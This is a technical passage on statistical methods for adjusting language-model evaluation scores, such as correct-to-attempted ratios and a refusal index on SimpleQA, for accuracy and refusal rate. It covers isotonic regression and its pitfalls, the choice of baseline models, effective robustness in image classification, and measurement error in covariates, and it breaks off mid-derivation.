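Hardy and colleagues give the isotonic R² the sign of Kendall's τ to show the direction of the relationship. They use this signed isotonic R² to find faulty benchmark questions, such as those with a wrong answer key, by checking whether models that do well on one question also do well on others. On three AI benchmarks, it ranked a randomly chosen faulty question as more suspicious than a sound one 86% to 91% of the time. It is also useful for summarizing evaluation scores, but the curve must be fitted in the direction that τ indicates. Their published formula always fits a rising curve,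 so a score that falls steadily as the rate grows would get 0 instead of −1.

### The end effect

In the C/A example, the two models with the highest c have residuals of exactly zero because there are almost no other models to compare them with. These zeros are therefore not evidence that the two models score as expected.

A formula for the fitted values makes the reason clear. Mammen and Yu (2007), in *Additive isotone regression*, give it in this form, where i is the model's position in the sorted list:

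fᵢ = max over s ≤ i of [ min over t ≥ i of the average of y_s, …, y_t ]

For the model with the highest rate, i is n and t can only be n as well. Its fitted value is then the highest average among all the runs of models that end with it:

fₙ = max over s ≤ n of the average of y_s, …, yₙ

One of these runs contains only the model with the highest rate, so fₙ can't be lower than yₙ, and that model can't have a positive residual when the curve rises. If it also has the highest score, as Qwen3-235B does, including any other model would lower the average, so it forms its own block and its residual is zero. The residual would be zero whether its C/A were 0.59 or 0.99.

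GPT-4.1 has the second-highest c, and its C/A of 0.36 lies between that of the block below it and that of Qwen3-235B above it. So it also gets its own step, even though it refused only 6% of questions and its C/A is barely higher than that of models with about half its c.

The model with the lowest rate can never have a negative residual under a rising curve, or a positive one under a falling curve. This can be misleading, as the falling fit for RI shows. Haiku and Sonnet 4 both have an RI of 0.52, but Haiku has the lowest c and forms its own block, so its residual is 0, while Sonnet 4's is +0.20. With a rising curve, Haiku's residual is +0.20 and Sonnet 4's is +0.16.

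This matters most for anyone assessing a new frontier model, which is likely to have the highest accuracy in the set. Isotonic regression can't show that such a model does better than its accuracy predicts. One remedy is to fit the curve to the other models and extend its top step. Qwen3-235B would then have an expected C/A of 0.36 and a residual of +0.23 instead of 0. But this expected value comes from GPT-4.1 alone, and extending the step assumes that C/A stops rising beyond GPT-4.1's accuracy.

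Another option is bounded isotonic regression, one of the methods in *On Degrees of Freedom of Projection Estimators* (2015). It limits the gap between the highest and lowest fitted values, so the curve can't stretch all the way to a single extreme model. In the C/A example, the gap is 0.41, and limiting it to 0.30 would give Qwen3-235B a residual of about +0.10. The residual then depends on the limit, and the evaluator needs to justify that limit without relying on the same 16 models.

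### How much the curve removes from pure noise

A flexible curve will follow some of the noise in a small set of scores. For isotonic regression there is an exact formula for how much. If the scores have no relationship to the rate, no two models have the same rate, and the evaluator has fixed the direction in advance, the average isotonic R² is

(Hₙ − 1)/(n − 1),  where  Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

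The mathematics for independent normal noise with equal variance comes from the literature on order-restricted inference, the branch of statistics for quantities whose order is known. The standard textbooks are by Barlow and colleagues (1972) and by Robertson, Wright and Dykstra (1988). Soloff, Guntuboyina and Pitman (2018), in *Distribution-free properties of isotonic regression*, cite the second book for the normal case and prove that the noise doesn't need to be normal.

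Their proof also explains where the formula comes from. For n independent noise values with mean 0 and variance 1, the running averages are the first value, the average of the first two, and so on. Soloff and colleagues show that if the fitted values and the running averages are each sorted from lowest to highest, each fitted value has the same distribution as the running average of the same rank. An average of k noise values has an expected square of 1/k. Adding these up for k from 1 to n gives the fitted curve's expected sum of squares, Hₙ. Of that, 1 belongs to the overall mean, which R² doesn't count, so the curve accounts for Hₙ − 1 out of a total of n − 1.

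The last column below gives the average R² of an ordinary straight line on the same noise, which is 1/(n − 1).

| Number of models or settings | Isotonic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

These are averages, and results for small sets vary a lot. With four points of pure noise, the best-fitting rising curve is flat a quarter of the time, so subtracting it removes none of the variation in the scores. One time in 24, the four scores are already in rising order, so the curve passes through every point and subtracting it removes all the variation.

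The formula applies to real differences between models as well as noise. Soloff and colleagues' theorem covers any set of values in random order, including a fixed list of scores assigned to the models at random. If a score measures judgement perfectly and judgement is unrelated to accuracy, an isotonic fit on c with 16 models will still remove 16% of the variance in judgement on average, and a fit on 8 settings will remove 25%.

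When there are ties, the curve has fewer distinct rates to fit and removes less. *On the risk of convex-constrained least squares estimators under misspecification* (2017) shows that if the models form m groups of equal size, Hₘ replaces Hₙ. The 16 models have 12 distinct values of c, which gives (H₁₂ − 1)/15, or 0.14. This is an approximation because the groups contain one to three models. However, Robertson and Wright's *On Approximation of the Level Probabilities and Associated Distributions* (1983) found that treating groups as equal is reasonable when their sizes vary moderately.

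The C/A result of 0.57 is well above 0.14 and clearly more than noise would usually produce, while the RI result of 0.03 for a rising curve is below 0.14. The RI result of 0.19 for a falling curve is slightly above 0.14, but if the evaluator chose the direction after seeing the data, the average from noise could be as high as 0.28. These data therefore give no good reason to think that RI depends on c, though 16 models are too few to rule out a dependence.

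When the score depends on the rate, the fitted curve follows more of the noise. Suppose the true curve has two flat steps with eight models on each. Under the bound that Soloff and colleagues use, the fitted curve's total squared error can reach 2H₈, or 5.4, times the noise variance, compared with 3.4 times when the true curve is flat across all 16. If the true curve is steep and the noise is small, every model gets its own step and no noise is left in the residuals.

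A large number of steps is a warning sign of overfitting. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) calls this number the fit's degrees of freedom and uses it to measure the curve's complexity. For pure noise, the average number of steps is also Hₙ, or about 3.1 with 12 distinct rates. The curve fitted to the F-score has 11 steps, so it follows that score almost model by model.

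### Removing both rates at once

Mammen and Yu describe how to find the two curves of an additive isotonic regression, one for c and one for r, by running the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm in turns, a procedure known as backfitting:

1. Start with both curves at zero.
2. Fit the curve for c to the scores.
3. Subtract that curve from the scores, and fit the curve for r to what is left.
4. Subtract the curve for r from the original scores, and fit the curve for c again.
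5. Repeat until neither curve changes.

For example, the four runs in the previous section's table have an average C/A of 0.4875 at c = 0.30 and 0.65 at c = 0.40. These averages form the first curve for c. Subtracting it leaves an average of −0.131 at r = 0.20 and +0.131 at r = 0.50, which is the curve for r. A second round changes nothing, because each value of c occurs once with each value of r. Adding the two curves gives the fitted values in that table, such as 0.65 − 0.131 = 0.519 for the first run. Real data are less balanced, so the procedure takes more rounds.

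Mammen and Yu prove that the sum of the curves converges to the best additive fit, but the individual curves may not be unique. If c and r rank the models in the same order, for example, the evaluator can move any share of one curve to the other without changing the sum. The residuals stay the same, but the separate curves then don't show how much of the score comes from accuracy and how much from refusals.

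A more serious problem arises if c and r put the models in opposite orders and both curves rise. The curve that rises with r must then fall as c rises, so the fit is again the sum of a rising and a falling curve, and it can reproduce any set of scores. Even a perfect measure of judgement would have residuals of zero, so an evaluator may learn nothing about the score from a zero residual. This can happen when the evaluator fits the curves to one model's runs on the same dataset under several prompts, since more cautious prompts raise r and usually lower c.

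Across the 16 models on SimpleQA, the correlation between c and r is −0.66, so the problem is present but milder. Mammen and Yu ran simulations with various correlations between the two covariates and compared each fitted curve with the fit obtained when the other curve was known exactly. At a correlation of −0.9, not knowing the other curve raised the squared error by 45% with 200 data points and by more than 20% with 800. At a correlation of −0.5, the increase was 12% or less. Few evaluators have close to 200 models, so they should check the correlation between c and r before removing both. The noise formula for a single curve gives only a minimum here, since two curves must remove at least as much as one.

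### Straight lines, logits and splines

Isotonic regression isn't always the best choice of curve. The main alternatives are a straight line, a logit line and a smooth monotone spline.

To fit a logit line, the evaluator takes the logit of both the score and the rate, fits a straight line, and converts the predictions back into shares. The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity as p goes from 0 to 1. Work on effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on unusual data with the accuracy predicted from its accuracy on ordinary data, often uses lines like this. The table below gives the C/A residuals of five of the models under three of the curves.

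| Model | Isotonic curve | Straight line | Logit line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.23 | +0.33 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.16 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | +0.09 | +0.16 |
| R² on the original scale | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The two Claude models are well above expectation under every curve, but the results for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B depend on which curve is used. Both lines predict C/A at high c from the other 14 models, and they put GPT-4.1 below expectation and Qwen3-235B above it. The isotonic curve makes no such prediction and leaves both at zero. Its higher R² isn't a reason to prefer it, because by construction it has the highest R² of any rising curve.

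A straight line is better when there are fewer than about ten models or settings, or when the rates cover a narrow range, over which most curves are nearly straight. It removes less noise than an isotonic curve, and the evaluator can extend it to a model with a higher rate than any in the set. However, it may predict impossible values, such as a C/A above 1, and any bend in the true relationship stays in the residuals.

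The logit line avoids impossible values and suits scores that level off near 0 or 1, so it is a better choice when the models range from very weak to nearly perfect. It can't be used for scores of exactly 0 or 1, or for the weighted score and RI when they are negative. It also gives extra weight to small differences near the ends of the scale. The gap between a c of 0.02 and 0.03 is larger in logits than the gap between 0.34 and 0.38, and a few questions more or less can move a model noticeably at such low values.

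A monotone spline is a smooth curve made of several short pieces that never reverses direction. It can follow a bend that a line would miss, and it avoids the sudden jumps of the isotonic staircase, which gives GPT-4.1 an expected C/A of 0.36 at c = 0.34 and Qwen3-235B an expected C/A of 0.59 at c = 0.38. The evaluator must choose the number of pieces or the amount of smoothing, and with 16 models that choice can determine the result. With 50 or more models the choice matters less, and a spline is probably the best option for ranking individual models.

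Isotonic regression is the right tool for testing whether any monotone function of the rate could account for a score. If even this most flexible monotone curve leaves most of the variance unexplained, as with RI and c, no simpler monotone curve in the same direction will do better. A high isotonic R² in a small set is weaker evidence, because the curve partly fits noise. An evaluator interpreting the residuals of individual models, especially the model with the highest rate, should also fit at least one of the other curves and check whether the sign of the residual stays the same. All four methods treat the rate as exact, although it is estimated from a limited number of questions.

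## Choosing the models and settings to fit on

A residual is a run's score minus the expected score from a curve fitted to a baseline set of runs, so its meaning depends on which runs are in that set. The same run can be above its expected score when the baseline is other models' runs and below it when the baseline is the same model's other runs.

### Within a setting, within a model, or pooled

A setting is one combination of prompt and dataset. An evaluator who has run several models in several settings can group the runs in three ways:

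- A within-setting fit has one curve per setting, fitted across all the models. The residual shows whether a model scores above other models with the same rate.
- A within-model fit has one curve per model, fitted across all its settings. The residual shows whether a run is above that model's own trend.
- A pooled fit has a single curve for every run of every model.

Suppose models A and B each take tests X and Y under two prompts. Both models refuse 20% and 40% of the questions on X, and 30% and 50% on Y. The prompt makes no difference to their scores. A scores 0.10 higher than B on both tests, and both models score 0.20 lower on Y, which is harder. (The figures are invented.)

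| Runs (both prompts) | Score | Within-setting residual | Within-model residual | Pooled residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, test X | 0.60 | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Model A, test Y | 0.40 | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Model B, test X | 0.50 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Model B, test Y | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

The best-fitting non-decreasing curve on the refusal rate is flat in all three cases, so each fit only subtracts an average. The within-setting residuals keep the gap between the models but remove the gap between the tests. The within-model residuals keep only the gap between the tests, so A and B have identical residuals. The pooled residuals mix the two gaps, so B on test X looks better than A on test Y, although A is the better model on both tests. Ranking models by pooled residuals therefore requires at least that every model took every test.

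Pooling is also a problem because the way a score changes as a single model becomes more cautious may not match the way scores differ between cautious and bold models. A pooled curve blends the two relationships, and the blend depends on how many runs of each model are in the set.

### Why a within-model fit removes the model's level

The identical residuals of A and B are not an accident of the example. Suppose f is the best rising curve for one model's k runs, and eⱼ is the residual of run j. Adding a constant a to f gives another rising curve, whose squared error is

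Σ(eⱼ − a)² = Σeⱼ² − 2aΣeⱼ + ka²

This is smallest when a equals Σeⱼ/k, the average residual. Since f is already the best rising curve, no shift can improve it, so the best a is 0. The average residual is therefore zero for every model.

By the same argument, if all of a model's scores go up by 0.10, its curve also goes up by 0.10 and its residuals stay the same. The residuals from a within-model fit therefore don't show whether a model has excellent or poor judgement across all settings.

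The proof requires only that shifting any curve in the family up or down gives another curve in the family. It therefore also applies to falling curves, additive fits and ordinary straight lines with an intercept. Applied to one setting at a time, it shows that the within-setting residuals average zero in every setting, which is why the gap between tests X and Y disappeared. It doesn't quite apply to the logit line, because the evaluator fits that line on one scale and measures the residuals on another.

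Pan and colleagues appear to have used a within-model fit in their ranking test. Their main text describes isotonic regression "across different setups for each model", and the appendix also starts from one model's scores in k settings. However, the appendix's formula for removing a single rate sums over i, the letter it uses for models, which taken literally would put different models into one fit. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the sum stops at k, the number of settings, and the formula for removing both rates sums over j, the letter for settings. Another version of the same appendix has j in both formulas. The program printed in the paper calculates the Refusal Index (RI) and contains no isotonic regression, so it can't confirm the grouping. Pan and colleagues say their supplementary materials include source code for all the metrics, and anyone repeating the test should check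 the grouping there.

The grouping matters because Pan and colleagues used the residuals to rank models in each of eight settings (four prompts on SimpleQA and four other benchmarks). With a within-model fit, the top-ranked model in a setting is the one furthest above its own trend, and a model gets no credit for being better than the others in every setting. That is an odd way to decide which model is best at refusing. With only eight points per curve, the fit also removes, on average, a quarter of the variation by chance.

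An evaluator who wants to remove the effect of caution within models but keep the differences between them can fit

score = level of the model + f(rate)

with a separate level for each model and one curve for all of them. The fit alternates between two steps, as in additive isotonic regression. The evaluator fits f to the scores minus the current levels, then sets each level to the average of the model's scores minus f, and repeats. In the example, A's level comes out 0.10 above B's, as it should. This assumes that the curve has the same shape in every model. It also needs models whose rates overlap. If A never refuses more than 30% of questions and B never refuses less than 50%, a jump in f between those rates can stand in for a difference in level, and the data can't separate the two.

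### When the groupings disagree

Results differ widely on whether RI depends on the refusal rate. For Pan and colleagues' four-prompt experiment, the table shows the change from each model's least cautious run to its most cautious, as a fraction of the model's average.

| Model | Change in refusal rate | Change in RI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | +2.04 | +0.42 |
| Qwen2-35B (the paper's label) | +0.95 | −0.19 |
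| Mistral-123B | +0.93 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.54 | +0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.43 | −0.07 |
| Average | +0.98 | +0.07 |

RI rose in three models and fell in two. Gemma had the least stable RI and the largest change in refusal rate, so caution could still have a small effect on RI. But two other models' refusal rates changed by nearly the average amount, and their RIs moved in opposite directions.

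The comparison between models gives a very different result. Across the 16 models' results on SimpleQA, the best-fitting rising curve of RI against refusal rate has an isotonic R² of about 0.57. This is well above the average for pure noise, even if the evaluator chose the curve's direction after seeing the data. Pan and colleagues report no strong correlation between RI and refusal rates, which is hard to reconcile with these results, though they may have averaged RI over several runs first.

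Both findings can be true. Prompting changes how readily a model refuses but not what it knows. Developers train their models differently, though, and one that trains a model to refuse more may also train it to refuse the questions it would get wrong. The two Claude models fit this description, since they refuse often and share the highest RI.

Subtracting the curve fitted across models would remove this advantage. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has the highest refusal rate, so its residual would be exactly 0, and a reader might conclude that its judgement was ordinary. But the prompting experiment gives little reason to think that caution produced the high RI, so adjusting RI for refusal rate across models probably removes more judgement than bias. This isn't conclusive, because training a model to be cautious may affect RI in ways that a cautious prompt does not.

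### Effective robustness in image classification

Researchers who study image classifiers have thought harder than most about which models belong in the baseline. Their score is accuracy on unusual images, and their covariate is accuracy on ordinary ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, called the residual effective robustness:

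effective robustness = acc_out − β(acc_in)

Here acc_in is a model's accuracy on a standard test, usually ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The term acc_out is the model's accuracy on a test with a distribution shift, such as photographs that other people collected in a different way. The function β gives the expected acc_out for a model with a given acc_in.

Their example shows why the raw scores are not enough. One model drops from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted test, and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted test but loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. If models with those standard accuracies usually got 71% and 85% on the shifted test (figures invented for illustration), the residuals would be +4 points for the first model and −9 for the second.

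For β, Taori and colleagues used a logit line:

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

Here expit is the inverse of the logit, and w and b are fitted by least squares. They tested 204 models but fitted the line on only the 78 standard ones, which were trained on the usual ImageNet data with no special effort to make them robust. The other models included 86 that used a technique to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data.

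With this restriction, a model with a residual of zero is as robust as ordinary training would make it at that accuracy, and a positive residual is a gain over ordinary training. If Taori and colleagues had fitted the line to all 204 models, a technique that worked would have raised the line and made its own benefit look smaller. An evaluator testing a method that teaches language models to say "I don't know" could likewise fit the curve only on models trained without that method.

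The line fitted well on three of the four datasets that other people had collected differently. Its r² was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, a remake of the original test, and 0.95 on both ObjectNet and a set of video frames. On a second set of video frames it was 0.83, which Taori and colleagues attributed partly to categories that matched ImageNet's poorly. Because the line fitted so closely, even small residuals were worth examining. Most robustness techniques gave no gain beyond their effect on standard accuracy. The largest gains at high accuracy came from training on more data, but they were only 2.1 points for one model trained on 11,000 image categories and 1.5 points for several trained on a billion Instagram pictures. More data alone did not guarantee a gain, since one model trained on 300 million images had a residual of −0.23 points.

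A model can also have a positive residual and be less accurate than comparable models. Researchers train some classifiers on images deliberately altered to cause mistakes. On tests of whether a classifier stays correct across nearly identical video frames, these models had average residuals of +6.7 and +4.9 points, but their raw accuracy on the shifted frames averaged 8.5 and 0.7 points lower than that of comparable models trained without the technique. Their residuals were positive because their standard accuracy had fallen so much that the fitted curve predicted even lower accuracy on the shifted frames. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in acc_out when researchers add a technique to a model, and want a useful technique to improve both this and the residual. Evaluators of language models can likewise report the change in the raw score next to the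 change in the residual.

The logit line doesn't suit every test. ImageNet-A consists of images that a particular classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. Models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 do hardly better than chance on it, and above that point accuracy climbs steeply. Taori and colleagues had to fit separate lines on either side of this "knee". An isotonic curve would follow the knee without anyone having to specify where it is. Even so, the knee comes from how the researchers built the test, and a language benchmark made up only of questions that one model failed could have the same problem.

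### Models trained on different data

The baseline also depends on the test that supplies the covariate. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that changing this test can change which models seem more robust. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet accuracy as the covariate, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line and seemed more robust, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when the covariate was accuracy on a test made from YFCC.

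Each group of models benefited from the reference test that resembled its training data less. A model does worse on such a test, so the curve predicts a lower score for it on the shifted test too, and its actual score looks better by comparison.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use both reference tests at once, with x and y as the two accuracies:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

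They tried this on 148 models trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (a set of small pictures in ten categories) or a mixture. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.2, a newer version of the CIFAR-10 test, with errors and residuals in percentage points.

| | CIFAR-10 accuracy only | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the fit | 0.981 | 0.996 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.22 | 0.95 |
| Average residual, ImageNet models | +3.91 | +0.56 |
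| Average residual, CIFAR-10 models | −1.65 | −0.76 |
| Average residual, mixed models | −0.64 | +0.03 |

Most of the ImageNet models' apparent robustness disappeared. The first fit had an R² of 0.981 but still favoured a group of 89 models by almost four points, so a high R² doesn't rule out a bias in favour of one group. The same approach shrank the advantage earlier work had reported for CLIP, a type of model that learns from images paired with captions.

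Shi and colleagues needed models with many combinations of the two accuracies to find the two weights, so they trained some on parts of a dataset and others on mixtures of datasets in varying proportions. They fitted the baseline on models from every source so that it would not favour any one source, and held out some downloaded and fine-tuned models for evaluation. They also assume that the training datasets resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted test, and warn that covering more than two datasets could be expensive.

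Language models differ in their training data at least as much as these classifiers do, and developers rarely publish the details. If an evaluator uses the correct-answer rate on SimpleQA to adjust a score from a different test, heavy training on similar trivia would raise a model's correct-answer rate and therefore its expected score, which would lower its residual. A model trained mostly on code and mathematics might get a misleadingly high residual because its correct-answer rate is low. An evaluator with a few dozen models can add accuracy on a second knowledge test to the fit, but this is risky with only 16. It is safer then to repeat the single-covariate fit with the second test and check whether the models' residuals keep their signs.

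### Leaving the judged model out

Including a model in the baseline set affects the fitted curve and therefore the model's own expected score. To prevent this, the evaluator can refit the curve without that model and compare the model's score with the new curve. The table shows the results for five of the 16 models in the previous section's fit of C/A on c.

| Model | c | Residual, all 16 in the fit | Residual, model left out |
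|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.02 | +0.19 | at least +0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.09 | +0.23 | +0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.13 | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0 | −0.23 to +0.01 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.38 | 0 | at most +0.23 |

Sonnet 4's residual grows by more than half because its own high score no longer raises the block's average. The models just below and just above it in c both have an expected C/A of 0.21, so a curve that passes through them and never falls must also equal 0.21 at Sonnet 4.

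Removing GPT-4.1 leaves a gap in the curve between c = 0.19, where the expected C/A is 0.35, and c = 0.38, where it is 0.59. Within the gap, a rising curve can take any value between those two scores. Some software joins the two points with a straight line, which gives GPT-4.1 a residual of −0.18, but a residual of +0.01 would fit the data equally well. Haiku and Qwen3-235B are at the two ends of the range, so the other models limit their expected scores on one side only. For Haiku, that one limit is enough to show that it scores above expectation.

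Leaving runs out is just as sensible in a within-model fit, though a model with four runs then has only three points to fit. It doesn't restore the model's overall score level, because raising all the model's scores by the same amount still raises the curve by that amount.

### Model families

Leaving a model out of the fit is not enough if closely related models stay in. Pan and colleagues' 16 entries come from eight developers. Four of the entries are Alibaba's Qwen models, and two of those are Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on and off. They found that a model's family predicted its RI better than its size or accuracy did. The Claude models and all the Qwen models except Qwen3-235B were above their regression line, and the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models were below it.

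If six unrelated models on a flat stretch of the curve score 0.30 and four models from one family score 0.40, fitting all ten gives an expected score of 0.34 and a residual of +0.06 for each model in the family. Leaving out only the model being judged raises its residual to +0.07. Leaving out the whole family raises it to +0.10, the actual difference between the family and the other models. The evaluator should therefore leave out the whole family to judge whether a developer's models are unusual. To judge whether a new version improves on its siblings, the evaluator should keep the siblings in the fit or, better, use them alone as the baseline.

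In the C/A example, this precaution doesn't change Anthropic's results. With both Claude models left out, Sonnet 4 still gets +0.37 and Haiku still gets +0.22, because the two are too far apart in c to affect each other's expected scores.

Related models also make a fit look better supported than it is. If the models in each family were exact copies, 16 entries from eight developers would amount to eight observations, and the average isotonic R² from pure noise would be 0.25 instead of 0.16. Choosing the curve's direction after seeing the data could raise that to about 0.49. The R² of 0.57 for RI on refusal rate is still higher, but by a much smaller margin. Models in the same family are not exact copies, so the right noise figure lies between those for eight and 16 independent observations. A simple check is to drop one developer at a time and refit. Giving each family the same total weight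 in the least-squares fit also stops a developer from dominating the curve just by releasing many models.

### Models beyond the baseline's range

Extending the curve to a frontier model is riskier the further that model is from the baseline. Suppose a new model answers 70% of SimpleQA correctly, while the best of the 16 models answers 38%. The new model's C/A can't be lower than its correct-answer rate, so it is at least 0.70 however often it refuses.

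| Curve, extended to c = 0.70 | Expected C/A | Residual of a model that refuses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic, top step extended | 0.59 | +0.11 |
| Logit line | 0.58 | +0.12 |
| Straight line | 0.77 | −0.07 |

The first two curves predict a C/A that no model with this correct-answer rate could have. They would give every such model a positive residual, including one that never abstains. The straight line predicts a possible value, but only because its slope happens to be steep enough. The sign of the residual therefore depends on which curve the evaluator extends.

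If a new model is more accurate than every model used to fit the curve, the evaluator can add other recent models with similar accuracy, or move the comparison to a harder dataset on which the new model's correct-answer rate falls among those of the others. Adding more of the older, less accurate models won't fill the gap. The drawback of a harder dataset is that a within-setting residual then describes judgement about harder questions. If neither option is possible, it is better to publish the model's raw score and its rates without a residual.

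## Allowing for noise in the rates and in the residual

A model's correct-answer rate would differ slightly on another set of similar questions. Because the fit doesn't account for this sampling error, it removes too little of accuracy's effect on the score.

### The effect that stays in the residual

Suppose a model's observed rate is x = t + e, where t is its true rate and e is sampling error, and its score depends only on the true rate, so that y = a + bt. The reliability of the rate, λ, is the share of its variance across models that comes from real differences between them:

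λ = var(t) / [var(t) + var(e)]

A least-squares line has the slope cov(x, y)/var(x). Because the sampling error is unrelated to the true rate, cov(x, y) is b · var(t), and the slope is λb instead of b. Apart from a constant, subtracting the line leaves

bt − λb(t + e) = (1 − λ)bt − λbe

The first term on the right is the problem. A share 1 − λ of the effect of true accuracy remains in the residual.

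With 200 questions and c near 0.10, the error variance is c(1 − c)/200, or about 0.00045. How much this matters depends on how far apart the models are.

| | Wide field | Close field |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true rates | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Variance of true rates | 0.0121 | 0.0009 |
| Reliability, λ | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Share of the effect left in the residual | 4% | 33% |

The wide field has about the same spread as the 16 models that Pan and colleagues tested on SimpleQA. The close field is more like the top of a leaderboard, where the evaluator would need about 2,700 questions to get λ back to 0.96. These figures are slightly pessimistic because all the models answer the same questions. An easy set of questions raises every model's rate together, which moves the whole curve but doesn't change the models' order.

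A single λ is also an average over models, and the measurement error in c varies between them. On 200 questions, the error variance is 12 times as large for a model with c = 0.38 as for one with c = 0.02. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services on an estimated capability score for each model, similarly warns that the index inherits the score's measurement error, which is far from uniform.

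Isotonic regression has the same weakness, though its curve has no single slope. Noise in the measured rates puts some models in the wrong order, so the fit averages their scores with those of the wrong neighbours and the curve comes out too flat.

The leftover effect of accuracy can be mistaken for evidence of a stable ability beyond accuracy. Suppose two tests each produce a score that depends only on true accuracy, and the evaluator adjusts each score using an accuracy rate measured on its own set of 200 questions. If there is no other noise, the two sets of residuals have a correlation of 1 − λ, which is 0.33 in the close field. If the evaluator uses the same noisy rate for both scores, the correlation is 1.

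### False claims of a distinct ability

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) argue in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* that psychologists often make this mistake. Their opening example simulates 120 summer days on which hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, only reduced it to 0.33. Ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths independently of the heat ratings in 92% of 10,000 repeats of the simulation.

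Westfall and Yarkoni then calculated how often this happens in more typical studies. The table shows the chance of finding a statistically significant separate effect when the covariate fully explains the relationship. That chance should be 5%. The covariate has the listed correlation with both the predictor and the outcome.

| Sample size | Correlation | Reliability 0.4 | Reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
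| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

Larger samples make the error more likely because they give the test enough power to detect the leftover effect. The error rate usually peaks at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. Errors can be even more common with the stronger claim that two measures reflect different abilities because each predicts the outcome after controlling for the other. With 300 people, reliabilities of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, the tests wrongly supported this claim more than 65% of the time when both measures reflected the same ability.

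The sample size here is the number of models, and few evaluators have more than 50, so the first row is the closest match. This is only mildly reassuring, because scores such as the F-score correlate with accuracy at well above 0.6, and an evaluator who counts every run as a separate observation can reach the larger sample sizes without adding models.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation modelling, which estimates the measurement error as part of the fit. They tried it on 604 people who had taken two personality questionnaires. With ordinary regression, both questionnaires' versions of the same trait repeatedly came out as independent predictors of behaviour. With structural models, this almost never happened for the three traits that psychologists consider identical in the two questionnaires. But the method needs a lot of data. To detect a partial correlation of 0.2 with 80%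 power, it needed about 200 people with a perfect covariate, 400 with a reliability of 0.8 and 2,300 with a reliability of 0.4, which makes it hard to use on language models because nobody has 400 comparable ones.

When a covariate has been measured only once, a practical fallback is to assume a value for its reliability, repeat the analysis over a range of values, and report the values for which the conclusion holds. In one example, two agreeableness scales both predicted drug use only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92, but the estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79.

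### Correcting the slope

If the fitted curve is a straight line, the evaluator can divide its slope by λ and subtract the resulting steeper line. This removes true accuracy from the residual but adds more sampling error to it. In the close field, the residual's variance rises from 0.00030b² to 0.00045b².

The evaluator also has to estimate λ. The error variance follows from the number of questions, but 16 models give only a rough estimate of the total variance. If the observed rates have a variance of 0.00135, as they would on average in the close field, the usual 95% interval for that variance gives a λ between 0.39 and 0.86. An evaluator who divided by 0.39 when the true λ was 0.67 would subtract 1.7 times the real effect.

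Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, show that this kind of correction can fail badly. They correlated two measures of how difficult a training image is within each of 100 image categories, then divided each correlation by the square root of the product of the two estimated reliabilities. In 70 categories the result was above 1 in magnitude, which is impossible for a correlation. They also prove that estimating the correlation and the reliabilities from separate training runs doesn't solve the problem, because a reliability estimate close to zero still makes the result extremely large. They therefore correct only if both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then use the upper end of each confidence interval in the divisor. Applying this rule to the slope would mean dividing by 0.86, which undercorrects but can't produce an extreme result.

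An isotonic curve has no slope to divide, but the evaluator can still recompute the rates from a random half of the questions, refit the curve, and see how much the residuals change. If a model's residual changes a lot, noise in the rate from the full set of questions is probably affecting its original residual too.

### When the score and the rate share questions

The calculations above assume that the error in the rate is unrelated to the error in the score. Evaluators usually compute both from the same questions, so a model that happens to be asked several questions it can answer will have a higher c and a higher C/A. Li and Ni found a similar link between the errors in their two difficulty measures, which had a correlation of +0.28 when both measures came from the same training run.

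Let s be the slope that sampling errors alone would produce, which is the covariance of the two errors divided by the variance of the error in the rate. The fitted slope is then an average of the true slope and s:

fitted slope = λb + (1 − λ)s

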